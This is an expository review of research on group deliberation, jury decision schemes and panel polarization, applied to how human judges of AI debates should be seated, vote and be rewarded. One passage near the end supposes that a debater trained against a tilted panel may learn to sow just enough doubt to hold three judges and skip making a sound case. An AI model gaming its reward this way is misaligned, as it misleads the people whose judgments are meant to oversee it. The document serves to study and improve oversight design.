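### Seats assigned by lot in nineteen cities

Small panels drawn at random will sometimes be lopsided. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) examines a large event where this happened at many tables. In June 2010, the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in 19 American cities to discuss how to reduce the federal deficit. Staff handed out shuffled cards at the door to assign people to tables of about ten, so by chance some tables were mostly liberal, others mostly conservative, and others evenly mixed. Each table had a moderator and balanced reading material.

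The analysis covers 2,793 people at 339 tables. They rated six proposals on a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", before and after the day's discussion. The proposals included raising taxes on the rich, cutting defence, and slowing the growth of spending on programmes such as social security.

A change in one person's answer may be noise, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate two kinds of real movement. One is movement along a left–right scale they estimated from answers to several questions. The other is movement on a single proposal that the scale doesn't account for. Because the seating was random, they could treat differences between tables as an effect of who sat together.

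People moved toward the views of the others at their table. The more conservative the others were, the more conservative a person became, to a similar degree among liberals, moderates and conservatives. On most of the individual proposals, people at the same table also tended to shift together, regardless of their ideology. Participants who found the discussion informative were more likely to accept ideas from the other side, with liberals becoming more open to spending cuts and conservatives to taxing the rich. Esterling and colleagues found the same seating effects in data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

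The researchers argue that this contradicts Sunstein's law. If like-minded people drove one another to extremes, conservatives' shifts should have grown at an increasing rate as their tables became more conservative, and a graph of those shifts would curve upward. They found a straight line, or one that flattened slightly.

Esterling and colleagues have good evidence against polarization that accelerates as a table becomes more one-sided, but not against a steady shift toward the side the table favours. Suppose each person moves a fifth of the way toward the average of the others at the table. Opinions converge, the table's average stays the same, and the graph shows a straight line. If the people at each table also move a little further toward the side it favours, in proportion to how strongly it leans, the group has polarized, and the graph still shows a straight line, though a steeper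 one.

The more useful finding for organisers may be that seating changed people's opinions at all. A judge could end the day with a different view of teenagers' privacy if she were randomly seated at another table. More varied tables didn't reliably make people more moderate. With more disagreement around them, liberals became slightly more liberal and conservatives didn't change, though these differences weren't statistically significant.

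### Whether the group must decide

Stoner's students had to agree on an answer, while participants in deliberative polls never have to. Luskin and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference in their results. *The Deliberative Citizen* (Mendelberg, 2002), a review of research on group discussion, suggests that groups may override a stubborn minority when they must decide, but may listen to it fully when they meet only to talk.

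*Deliberation and Polarization*, a preprint, reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. They worked in like-minded or mixed groups, which either had to agree unanimously or adopted the median proposal. Groups moved toward a fair division regardless of their composition or decision rule, and selfish participants in mixed groups changed the most. *Deliberation in group decisions*, apparently an earlier paper on the same experiment, adds that even groups of only selfish people behaved less extremely than individuals did.

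So unanimity wasn't worse than a median rule. But every group in the experiment had to produce a joint decision, so the experiment didn't compare groups that must decide with groups that only talk, which is the comparison organisers most need. The subject may also matter, because most people know which answer looks decent when the choice is between keeping money and giving it to a refugee charity, whereas neither side of the contraception question is widely seen as the decent one.

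The effect disappeared when participants went back to deciding alone. A panel's joint verdict may therefore express an agreement that its members drop once they are alone, and a private second ballot would reveal this. In the Finnish immigration experiment, by contrast, opinions shifted even though participants gave them individually in a survey.

### Whether the question is about facts or values

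The most direct challenge to conferring comes from Mendelberg, who thinks discussion works best on questions of fact. She describes a 1978 experiment in which Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein brought together opposing groups of equal size. If people mainly wanted to look good to their own side, the two sides should have moved apart. If arguments mattered more, as the persuasive-arguments account holds, they should have moved toward each other. They largely did, but the account did worst on capital punishment, the most value-laden subject.

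Mendelberg also cites a 1987 experiment by Kaplan and Miller, in which mock juries awarded damages. When juries set compensation for a loss, a fairly factual task, the information jurors exchanged drove the result. When they set punitive damages, which depend on how much punishment seems right, pressure from the group's norms had more influence. She concludes that advocates of deliberation should promote it for issues of fact and look for alternatives to it for issues of value. She adds that people who have argued over something for years are unlikely to hear many new arguments about it.

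This is a good reason to worry about social pressure on contested value questions, but organisers can't use it to predict which way the pressure will push. A group whose norm is moderate may press its members toward moderation. The subject doesn't predict the outcome very well either. In Colorado, groups polarized on affirmative action and also on global warming, which involves many more facts. The deliberative polls covered immigration and the monarchy, where values clearly matter, but showed no general tendency to polarize.

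A panel can also discuss a value question without anyone announcing how they will vote. Organisers of deliberative polls discourage participants from stating which policy they prefer, but encourage them to say what a policy would do and why that would be good or bad. A judge could tell the others that her niece stopped seeing a doctor after the clinic phoned her home, and explain why that troubles her, without saying that she supports the privacy proposal.

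### How strong the evidence is for each factor

The table lists the factors that could explain why some groups polarize and others moderate.

| Factor | Evidence | Direction | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded or mixed group | Grönlund and colleagues; Esterling and colleagues | Opponents moved restrictive Finns 1.1 points further than allies did; Americans moved toward the views at their table | Random assignment |
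| Rules and a moderator | Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues | Less polarization in like-minded groups | Experiment that changed both at once |
| Required group decision | *Deliberation and Polarization* | Moderation under both unanimity and a median rule | Experiment, but every group had to decide |
| Balanced briefing | Deliberative polls set against older laboratory studies | Probably less polarization | Across studies that differ in many other ways |
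| Facts or values | Mendelberg | More social pressure on values; no clear direction of shift | Different tasks and subjects within experiments |
| Measure of change | Luskin and colleagues; Grönlund and colleagues | The same discussion can count as polarization or moderation | Arithmetic |

The evidence is strongest for the group's composition, because two research teams randomly assigned people to groups. But composition alone doesn't determine the outcome. Like-minded groups moved in different directions depending on how they talked, and the restrictive groups in Turku moved against their initial leaning. The evidence is next strongest for rules and a moderator. These probably explain much of the difference between deliberative polls and the older experiments, most of which gave people little more than a question to discuss.

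None of these experiments changed only the briefing, so the case for it is weaker than its prominence in deliberative polls suggests. A briefing makes sense if a one-sided pool of arguments causes polarization. But deliberative polls combine it with random seating, moderators and private answers, so comparing them with Stoner's groups can't separate the effects of each.

### How to seat fifteen judges

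Suppose the organisers draw 15 judges at random, and a secret first ballot on the privacy proposal comes out 9–6 in favour. If all 15 confer together, the group will be about the size of one in a deliberative poll, and its views will be clearly mixed. With rules and a moderator, there is no strong reason to expect polarization rather than moderation. The average view could still move by a point or so either way, and the organisers couldn't tell from one conversation whether another would have had the same effect.

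Three groups of five would give each judge more time to speak and produce three separate conversations. But small groups drawn from a balanced panel often aren't balanced. There are 5,005 ways to distribute the six judges who favour the parents among the 15 seats, and only 1,000 of these put exactly two in each group. So all three groups will start at 3–2 only about 20 percent of the time if the organisers seat the judges at random. In the other 80 percent, at least one group starts with four or five judges on the privacy side.

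The organisers know from the first ballot how each judge voted, so they can easily put three supporters and two opponents in each of the three groups without telling anybody the count. If the groups then all move in the same direction, the judges probably responded to something in the debate or to arguments that came up in all three discussions. If one group moves much further than the others, its own conversation probably caused the shift.

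Organisers who can afford only five judges can't rearrange them, and will often get a 4–1 panel by chance. The American tables suggest that the lone dissenter will move toward the other four. The four are harder to predict, since the restrictive groups in Turku moved against their own lean and the permissive groups moved slightly with theirs. If the judges confer without rules or a moderator, the language experiment gives more reason to expect polarization.

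A 4–1 panel may also be representative of the public. If 80 percent of the public favours privacy, about three quarters of randomly drawn five-person panels will start with at least four judges on that side, and replacing some of those judges with opponents would distort the vote. The organisers could instead invite two or three extra people who favour the parents to join the discussion, so that the panel hears from roughly equal numbers on both sides. Only the five randomly drawn judges' votes would count.

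## How discussion turns a split panel into a verdict

Studies of polarization and moderation measure a group's average opinion, but a panel usually has to return a verdict, and the two don't always change together. Suppose seven judges rate the privacy proposal 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2, and a rating above 5 counts as a vote in favour. The average is 5.6, and the proposal passes 4–3. If discussion raises all four supporters' ratings by a point, the average rises to 6.1 and the vote stays at 4–3. If discussion only lowers the 6 to a 4, the average falls only to 5.3, but the proposal loses. If it also raises the 7 to a 10, the proposal still loses, even though the average is now 5.7, higher than before the discussion.

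Group polarization on its own is more likely to widen a majority than to reverse one. The best records of how often discussion reverses a majority come from juries, most of which have to agree on an answer.

### How often the first majority prevails

For a University of Chicago project on juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and worked out how each jury had split on its first ballot. In *The American Jury* (1966), they reported that the side with a majority on that ballot won more than 90 percent of the time. They concluded that deliberation "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined".

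Later research has mostly supported the figure. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and found that the first majority's verdict prevailed about 90 percent of the time, both in mock juries and in several studies of real ones. In the felony trials that Waters and Hans studied, 89 percent of juries that began with a substantial majority for conviction, such as 8 of 12, convicted. Of those that began with a substantial majority for acquittal, 87 percent acquitted.

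These figures don't rule out an effect of discussion. Strong evidence can produce a majority on the first ballot and then persuade the remaining jurors, so the majority may win without pressuring them. The figures for real juries also rely on jurors' memories, and knowing the verdict may lead jurors to remember the first vote as closer to it than it was. Nearly a quarter of Waters and Hans's jurors said they had changed their minds while deliberating.

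Two experiments that Devine and colleagues describe suggest different reasons for the majority's success. In 1984 Garold Stasser and colleagues set up mock juries with a two-thirds majority and, in some of them, had two members of the majority argue for the other side. Whether jurors changed their minds depended on how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not on how many people had started on each side. A majority might therefore win mainly because it has more people to supply arguments. But when Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod had mock juries decide three charges in 1986, the content of the discussion mattered most for the first charge. Devine and colleagues think pressure from the larger faction mainly determined the later votes.

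The way a discussion is organised can also stop the majority from winning. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori gave a capital case to six-person mock juries split four to two. Half the juries talked as a single group and usually chose the death penalty. The other half first met in two groups of three, with both minority members in one group, where they outnumbered the third person. None of these juries chose death, and most could not agree. Organisers who break a panel into small groups before asking for a joint verdict could change the result in the same way.

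### Social decision schemes

A single success rate combines juries that began 11–1 with juries that began 7–5. In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed a more exact description, the social decision scheme, a table giving the probability of each verdict for each possible first split. One such scheme is that the majority always wins. Another, which for a long time had the most support, is that a two-thirds majority wins and otherwise the jury acquits.

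Researchers can estimate a scheme by counting the verdicts reached by groups that started with each split. They can also test a proposed scheme by predicting how often groups will return a given verdict and comparing that with how often real groups do. To get the prediction, they multiply the share of groups that start with each split by the scheme's probability of that verdict for that split, then add up the results.

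Devine and colleagues pooled the published results for juries of six and twelve. The table gives their figures for 1,662 six-person juries, most of them mock juries in criminal cases.

| First split (guilty–not guilty) | Juries | Verdict guilty | Verdict not guilty | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 52 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 5–1 | 164 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 365 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3–3 | 447 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
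| 2–4 | 344 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1–5 | 193 | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0–6 | 97 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

In six-person juries, a lone dissenter rarely converts the other five, whichever side she is on. But four jurors who favour conviction get their verdict less than half the time, while four who favour acquittal get theirs about four times in five. Larger juries show the same imbalance. Of 24 twelve-person juries that began 7–5 for conviction, two convicted, five acquitted and 17 hung.

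These rows are averages over many experiments with different trials and instructions. They describe criminal juries, so they can't be applied directly to a panel judging the health assistant. That panel would need its own table.

### The drift toward acquittal

Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found this imbalance when they pooled twelve studies in 1988. When two thirds of a jury initially favoured acquittal, the jury acquitted 94 percent of the time. When two thirds favoured conviction, it convicted only 67 percent of the time. The acquittal figure also varied much less across the studies, from 91 to 100 percent, while the conviction figure ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

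The likely reason is the standard of proof. A criminal jury may convict only if it has no reasonable doubt, so a juror arguing for acquittal only has to raise one, while a juror arguing for conviction has to remove them all. MacCoun and Kerr tested this explanation in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation* (1988), using groups of four that began split 2–2. They told some groups to apply the reasonable-doubt standard and others to apply the "preponderance" standard of civil trials, which favors whichever side has the stronger evidence. The reasonable-doubt groups tilted toward acquittal, but the preponderance groups tilted neither way.

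In the same experiment, some people listed arguments for each verdict on their own. Their preferences didn't shift toward leniency, but those of people who deliberated did. So the instruction seems to have had its effect only when people discussed the case. Since individual preferences shifted too, a panel that votes privately after conferring might show some of the same shift.

It is less clear how strongly real juries tilt. Of the ten juries Kalven and Zeisel found that had split evenly on the first ballot, half convicted. Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay later found 24 such juries, 71 percent of which convicted. In *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) looked for the tilt in real trials and did not find it. Waters and Hans did not find it either when they compared first votes with verdicts.

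In *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, Kerr and MacCoun (2012) defended their finding, arguing that the way researchers had coded data from real juries would hide a tilt toward acquittal. After correcting for this in three studies, they found the tilt, though it was weaker than in mock juries. They suggested that evidence is usually more one-sided in real trials than in experiments, where researchers often choose a close case. If so, a tilt should matter most when neither side is clearly stronger, as may often happen in a debate about values.

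### Seven judges and a public split 60 to 40

A small tilt in closely split panels can change many verdicts. Suppose 60 percent of the public would favour the privacy proposal after reading the debate, 40 percent would oppose it, and organisers draw many panels of seven at random. The table shows how often each initial split would occur and the proposal's chance of winning under two social decision schemes.

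| First split (for–against) | Share of panels | Chance privacy wins if the majority always prevails | Chance privacy wins if 4–3 panels tilt against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 2.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 6–1 | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–2 | 26.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–3 | 29.0% | 100% | 50% |
| 3–4 | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2–5 | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1–6 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0–7 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| **Privacy wins overall** | | **71.0%** | **56.5%** |

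If the judges vote alone and the majority decides, privacy wins in 71.0 percent of panels. The figure is the same if they confer until they agree and the majority always persuades the rest. Discussion then changes no verdicts, but every panel reports a unanimous one, although only 3 percent began unanimous.

In the last column, half of the panels that began 4–3 for privacy, the most common starting split, end up rejecting it, and no other panel changes its verdict. So privacy's share of the verdicts falls by 14.5 percentage points, to 56.5 percent. Nobody would notice the tilt by watching a single panel, because one judge moving from the majority to the minority looks like an ordinary change of mind.

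A tilt pushes panels toward the same side, whichever side starts with the majority. Group polarization would instead strengthen each panel's initial majority, moving a 4–3 panel for privacy toward 5–2 and a 3–4 panel toward 2–5. Running more panels therefore won't cancel out a tilt, but with enough panels the organisers could detect it by comparing first ballots with final verdicts.

### What could tilt a panel on a question of values

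The closest equivalent to reasonable doubt is a default in favour of the status quo. If judges feel a developer should adopt a rule only when the case for it is clear, three doubtful judges can stop four who favour it. An argument such as "we can't be sure this is safe for the girl" may work even if it doesn't show the alternative is safer.

Which side benefits then depends on how the organisers word the question. A "no" counts against privacy if they ask whether the assistant should keep the girl's questions private, but for privacy if they ask whether it should tell her parents. If half of the panels with a one-vote majority for "yes" ended up at "no", privacy would win 56.5 percent of the time under the first wording and 80.7 percent under the second, with no difference in public opinion. Organisers could check for this effect by giving each wording to half of their panels.

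They could also tell judges to choose the side that made the better case, even if it was only slightly better. That resembles the preponderance standard, which produced no tilt toward either side in MacCoun and Kerr's experiment. Irving and colleagues' instruction to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing also favours neither side.

In capital sentencing, a decision that depends heavily on values, split juries seem to lean toward the harsher option rather than the cautious one. Devine and colleagues mention some evidence that juries in real capital cases are more likely to choose death over life imprisonment when they begin without agreement, because undecided jurors tend to settle on death.

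One side's arguments may also be easier to make aloud to other judges. For example, few people want to seem indifferent to a child's safety in front of strangers, so a judge may keep her doubts about parental control to herself. The group would then hear fewer of the reasons behind her vote, and the other side could gain support even on panels where it started in the minority.

Discussion can also sway a panel for reasons unrelated to either side's case. MacCoun (1990), in *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, found that a defendant's looks affected mock jurors' judgments only after they had deliberated, when judgments of attractive defendants shifted toward acquittal. But Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller had found in 1978 that discussion could remove such biases. In an AI debate, individual judges might overlook a debater's warm tone until someone on the panel mentions how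 reasonable it sounded.

The order in which people speak can also affect the verdict. Davis and colleagues studied six-person mock juries that were evenly split. When members voted aloud one after another, 75 percent of juries went on to acquit if the jurors who favoured acquittal voted first, and 61 percent if those who favoured conviction did. When all members voted at once, 69 percent acquitted. In another experiment, juries considering three charges were more likely to convict on the middle one if they had started with the most serious. Organisers who give a panel several questions, or ask its members for their views in turn, should therefore vary the order between panels.

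### Verdicts on a scale

Judges sometimes have to choose an amount instead of a side. The best-known evidence on this comes from punitive damages, which an American civil jury can award to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the victim's loss. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein and colleagues gave more than 500 mock juries personal-injury cases in which a company might deserve punishment. The more than 3,000 jurors, all eligible for jury service, recorded their own judgments first and then deliberated in groups of six.

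Some juries rated how severely the company should be punished on a scale from 0 to 8, and their ratings became more extreme after discussion. If a rating above 4 had counted as a vote for punishment, such a change would mostly have widened the margin without changing the verdict.

Other juries chose a sum of money, and their awards were systematically higher than the median of what their members had wanted before the discussion. In 27 percent of these juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest sum any member had named beforehand.

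Sunstein and colleagues attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry": arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants a higher award can say that a small sum means nothing to a rich company, but it is harder to explain why a company that has behaved badly should pay less. Dollar awards also have no upper limit, whereas a juror who rates a company 8 out of 8 can go no higher.

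Discussion among six people made dollar awards more erratic and harder to predict than individuals' awards. This may be partly because a single member can have a large effect on the amount. Devine and colleagues describe a study in which the jury's final award had a correlation of 0.44 with the sum that the foreperson, the juror who leads the discussion, wanted beforehand. No study they reviewed found that forepersons had an outsized influence on whether the defendant was liable.

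A developer might likewise ask a panel how heavily to penalise an AI system for revealing a secret. Suppose seven judges suggest penalties of 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 50 points. The median is 3, and it would still be 3 if the last judge had said 500. If the judges discuss the question until they agree on a number, the one who said 50 may persuade the others to raise theirs, and it may be easier to argue that a penalty is too low to make any difference than that it is high enough. The developer could avoid much of this by letting the judges discuss the reasons for a penalty and then taking the median of their private answers. A scale with fixed ends, each explained by an example, would also help.

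### How colleagues affect votes on appeal courts

Unlike mock jurors, judges on the US federal courts of appeals decide real cases. They sit in panels of three, and two votes are enough to decide a case, so the third judge is free to dissent. Courts assign judges to panels at random, which lets researchers test whether the same kind of judge votes differently with different colleagues.

Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2003), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough measure of ideology. As they had predicted, appointees of the two parties voted differently in several areas of law, including affirmative action, sex discrimination, sexual harassment and disability. In those areas, the difference grew when a judge sat with two colleagues from her own party and shrank when she sat with two from the other. Sunstein and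 colleagues later extended the work to 6,408 published decisions from 1995 to 2004. Where the law was clear, judges tended to follow it whatever their party.

Because assignment was random, differences between the panels' cases are unlikely to explain these patterns. But the data cover only published decisions, and a panel's membership might affect which decisions it publishes. A larger problem is that the researchers could see the final votes but not what each judge thought before talking to the others. The results therefore show that colleagues influence a judge's vote, but not that discussion is the reason.

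A judge in the minority may not think a dissent is worth the trouble, since writing one takes time, may annoy people she will work with for years, and won't change the result. She may also trade her vote for a narrower ruling. In either case she goes along with a verdict she still thinks is wrong. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a statistical study of American judges, supports this kind of explanation. It reports that judges in the minority tend to go along with the majority and that a panel's composition affects votes, but it finds no group polarization. This conflicts with Sunstein and colleagues' view that like-minded judges make one another more extreme.

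Judges may also defer to a colleague's expertise. Miller and Curry, in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges who specialise in an area of law vote more consistently with their ideology in that area, and that judges who sit with a specialist are especially likely to vote in line with the specialist's ideology. If the other two judges defer to the specialist because she knows the law better, they may also adopt her politics without meaning to. On a panel judging the health assistant, judges who defer to a doctor's knowledge of clinics could also adopt her views about parents.

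The remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. A private second ballot would help if judges dissent less than they want to, because they could then vote against the majority without consequence. It would help much less if they have sincerely come to trust the specialist's judgment.

### What a unanimous verdict hides

Jurors don't always believe the verdicts they agree to. Waters and Hans asked jurors how they would have voted as a one-person jury. By the study's most cautious measure, at least one juror disagreed with the outcome in 38 percent of juries, and by another measure, in 54 percent. Only about a tenth of all jurors disagreed, usually one or two on a jury.

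Of these 351 dissenters, 82 held out until the jury hung, and the other 269 went along with the majority. Among dissenters who wanted to acquit, 35 percent held out, compared with 12.5 percent of those who wanted to convict. Those who gave in were less certain of their votes than other jurors, and more likely to say they'd had too little time to express their views. A few of them may have changed their minds but been counted as dissenters because they misread the question as asking what they thought before deliberating.

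In the seven-judge example, panels that reach the same unanimous verdict can start from very different first ballots. If the majority always persuades the rest, 41 percent of the panels that unanimously favour privacy began at 4–3, and only 4 percent began at 7–0. With the tilt against privacy, a third of the panels that unanimously reject it began with a majority in favour. Someone who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell how the panels had first voted, so unanimous verdicts from AI judges would also need to be checked against their first ballots.

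For a single decision, this may be acceptable. A court needs an answer it can enforce, and a panel that settles on one after serious discussion may have good reasons. The loss matters more when the panel's margin sets an AI system's reward. Suppose the reward for arguing for privacy is the share of judges in favour minus the share against. The debater earns 0.14 from a 4–3 vote in favour, but 1.00 if the same panel confers and becomes unanimous. The reward is seven times as large even though the first ballot was the same.

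Over many independent panels, the average reward would be 0.20, which matches the public's split of 60 to 40. If every panel agrees with its first majority, the average rises to 0.42. The tilt would bring it down to 0.13, which is closer to 0.20, but only because two errors partly cancel. Each debate would still receive a reward of either 1 or −1, so the system would get no sign that people disagree about the question. Organisers lose the same information if they let judges vote alone but record only the winner.

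A model trained to predict the panel's verdicts would have the same problem. Given only unanimous verdicts, it could not learn to distinguish a question on which nearly everyone agrees from one on which the panel began 4–3. Irving and Askell want an AI system to become more cautious when people disagree, but this model would give it little indication that they do. Developers can fix this by training the model on the first ballot as well as the verdict.

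A tilt would also affect what the debaters learn. Under the scheme in the last column of the seven-judge table, the debater arguing against the privacy proposal has an even chance of winning if it persuades only three judges, while its opponent needs five to be sure of winning. Over thousands of debates, the debater arguing against the proposal may learn that raising enough doubt to hold three judges is a better strategy than making a case that four would accept.

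## Whether hearing both sides does the work credited to discussion

People who discuss a case have usually heard evidence about it first, so the evidence may have caused some of the opinion change that researchers credit to discussion. Judges of an AI debate read arguments for both sides before they have a chance to confer. If balanced information causes most of the opinion change in deliberative events, conferring will add little, and organisers can save the expense. If discussion among participants causes most of it, judges who vote alone miss most of the benefit.

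*Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing decision-makers by lottery, argues that jurors need only balanced arguments and evidence. It says organisers shouldn't encourage jurors to talk to one another, because one person's flawed argument can spread to the rest. Its main evidence is an Australian jury that considered the future of a road.

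### Twelve jurors and a rainforest road

The Bloomfield Track is a rough 30-kilometre road through coastal rainforest in Far North Queensland. Environmental groups wanted it closed, and residents at its northern end wanted it kept open. In January 2000, organisers drew twelve jurors at random from 2,000 replies to a letter, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects.

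*Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes the four-day event. The jurors inspected the road on the first day, and heard and questioned witnesses on the second and third. On the fourth they discussed the evidence and wrote a report. They ranked five options before and after the event, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. Before, seven of the twelve ranked closure last and two ranked it first. Afterwards, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last.

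The jurors also filled in a survey at the end of the third day, before the formal discussion. Using this survey, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* that the jurors' attitudes had changed more during the information phase than during the discussion that followed. They call much of what happened in that first phase "deliberation within", in which people weigh the reasons on each side in their own heads.

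The finding comes from twelve people considering one road, with no control group. The information phase came first and lasted three times as long as the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer reply that if timing explained the result, opinions would have changed steadily and in proportion to the time spent, which they didn't.

A more serious problem is that the jurors were already talking to one another during the information phase. The timetable in Niemeyer and Blamey's report includes four hours of jury sessions before the third-day survey, and the jurors also had up to 20 minutes to talk before questioning each witness. We can therefore use the survey to compare the first three days with the last one, but not to isolate the effect of discussion from that of information.

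Chance also affected the information the jurors received. The bus ran late on the first day and turned back 10 kilometres short of the river, so the jurors visited the rainforest but did not see the isolated communities beyond it. Niemeyer and Blamey suspect that visiting those communities would have strengthened the case for keeping the road.

Goodin and Niemeyer also note that the jurors knew they would have to defend their views to one another later, which gave them a reason to listen carefully. If they did listen more carefully for that reason, some of the change before the discussion happened because they expected it. A judge who expects to confer about the health assistant may likewise read the debate more closely than one who expects only to vote. Organisers could test this by telling half their judges in advance that they will confer, then comparing the first ballots of the two groups.

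### The same test in three Scottish towns

Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, repeated the Australian comparison with 47 people on three juries, which considered what principles should govern wind farms. The juries heard witnesses for and against on one Saturday and discussed the question on another, two or three weeks later. The two phases were equally long. Jurors completed a survey at the start and end of each day, so the study could also measure changes in their answers during the break.

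The table gives the average results for all 47 jurors, with higher scores meaning more favourable views of wind power.

| Subject (range of scale) | Score at the start | Change on the witness day | Change during the break | Change on the discussion day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy (−12 to 12) | 2.64 | −3.11 | −0.02 | −0.81 |
| Wind farms nearby (−14 to 14) | 0.17 | −2.36 | +0.19 | −0.53 |
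| Planning of wind farms (−14 to 14) | 3.85 | −2.23 | −0.22 | −0.49 |

The discussion day accounts for only about a fifth of the total fall on each scale. These are averages, so they would not show whether jurors changed their minds in opposite directions. The order of events may also matter, but Thompson and colleagues cite citizens' assemblies in Canada that held the information session between two discussions and still found it the most influential part.

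Differences between the towns make the result harder to interpret. On energy policy, the Helensburgh jury's score fell by 7.00 points on the witness day, while the Aberfeldy jury's fell by 1.06, although both heard the same witnesses. A wind farm had been proposed near Helensburgh, while Aberfeldy already had a large one nearby. Helensburgh's jury also had few supporters of wind power, because several people who moderately favoured it did not turn up. The jurors worked in small groups that day to choose questions for the witnesses, so even this "information" effect may have depended partly on who was on the jury.

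### Experiments that separate the parts

A better test would compare people who have discussed a subject with people who have had the same information but haven't discussed it. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, came close to this within a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. Half of them deliberated about revenue sharing first, and the other half about the airport first.

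Halfway through, half the participants had deliberated about revenue sharing and half hadn't. Both groups had accepted the same invitation, received the same briefing and chatted with other participants, so a difference in their opinions of revenue sharing would suggest that the formal sessions had an effect. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that these sessions caused most of the change on revenue sharing. They had a smaller effect on opinions of the airport, probably because people had already heard and argued a great deal about it.

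This is the best evidence that reading a briefing isn't enough, but it comes from a small event, with 133 participants according to J-PAL. Formal sessions in a deliberative poll also normally include both discussion among participants and answers from experts. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, and judges who confer have only the discussion.

Most adults have heard arguments about parents' rights and teenagers' privacy, so the health-assistant debate is more like the airport question than the revenue-sharing one. Discussion might have more effect on a less familiar question, such as whether an AI agent should reveal a client's weak bargaining position.

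Thompson and colleagues also describe a 2011 Irish event whose organisers gave a control group the same information packs as the participants but no discussion. The control group's opinions changed less, which suggests that something beyond the packs mattered. However, people who receive a pack may only skim it, whereas a judge has to read the debate to do her job.

The American deficit meetings provide firmer evidence that other people influence opinions. Participants were seated at random, and Esterling and colleagues found that they moved toward the views of their own table. The reading material can't explain this, because every table had the same material. But every participant both read and talked, so the result doesn't show whether reading or talking changed opinions more.

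### Who said what to whom

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, looked for the effect of discussion in transcripts of an online deliberative poll held in January 2004. In 15 groups, 264 Americans discussed subjects such as the Iraq war and free trade. They could hear but not see one another. Software and human coders recorded whom each statement addressed and how well the speaker justified it.

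Of 2,332 statements about the subjects, 821 answered or addressed a particular person and the rest addressed the whole group. Nearly 90 percent of the statements to one person included some justification, compared with just under 69 percent of those to the group.

On four issues, Westwood then counted the justified statements each participant had received from people more liberal or more conservative than themselves. Each justified statement from a more liberal person was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Those from more conservative people were associated with smaller shifts in the conservative direction, which were statistically significant on three issues.

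Gains in knowledge didn't predict opinion change. Participants didn't generally become more extreme either. On most issues, roughly a quarter moved toward an end of the scale and a similar share moved toward the middle. Westwood concludes that persuasion between individuals drives most of the change in opinion.

But 24 of his 31 knowledge questions asked where presidential candidates stood. Someone can hear a new argument about free trade without learning which candidates support it, so the test may have missed the information that mattered. The topics were also familiar, and many people already held firm views on them.

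Regression to the mean could explain some of the link with persuasion. A participant who starts at the conservative end of the scale can receive statements from more liberal people but not from more conservative ones, and her second answer is likely to be somewhat more liberal anyway. Westwood's model controls for how far each person started from the group's median, but not on which side, so it can't fully separate persuasion from regression. He also assumed that people argued for the side they favoured, after checking a sample of 100 statements.

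### Whether people change places

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) study "opinion mixing", or how much an event changes the order of people's opinions. Suppose four judges rate the privacy proposal before discussion, then talk in one of two ways.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| After a discussion that keeps the order | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
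| After a discussion that mixes opinions | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Both discussions leave the panel with the same four ratings, the same average of 5 and the same 2–2 vote. In the first, everybody moved halfway toward the average, which could be simple conformity. In the second, Judges 1 and 4 changed sides.

Goyal and colleagues measure this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of people who stay in the same order minus the share who swap. There are six pairs of judges. All six stay in order after the first discussion, so tau is 1. After the second, three stay in order and three swap, so tau is 0.

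They applied the measure to two large online deliberative polls, one about the metaverse with 6,342 participants and one about generative AI with 1,529. Participants' opinions mixed more than the control group's on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second. The median tau in the first poll was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. In the second, it was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group.

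The effect is consistent but small. A tau of 0.296 means that about 35 percent of pairs swapped places among people who only answered the same survey twice, compared with about 38 percent among participants in that poll. The control groups received no briefing, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra swapping came from reading or from talking.

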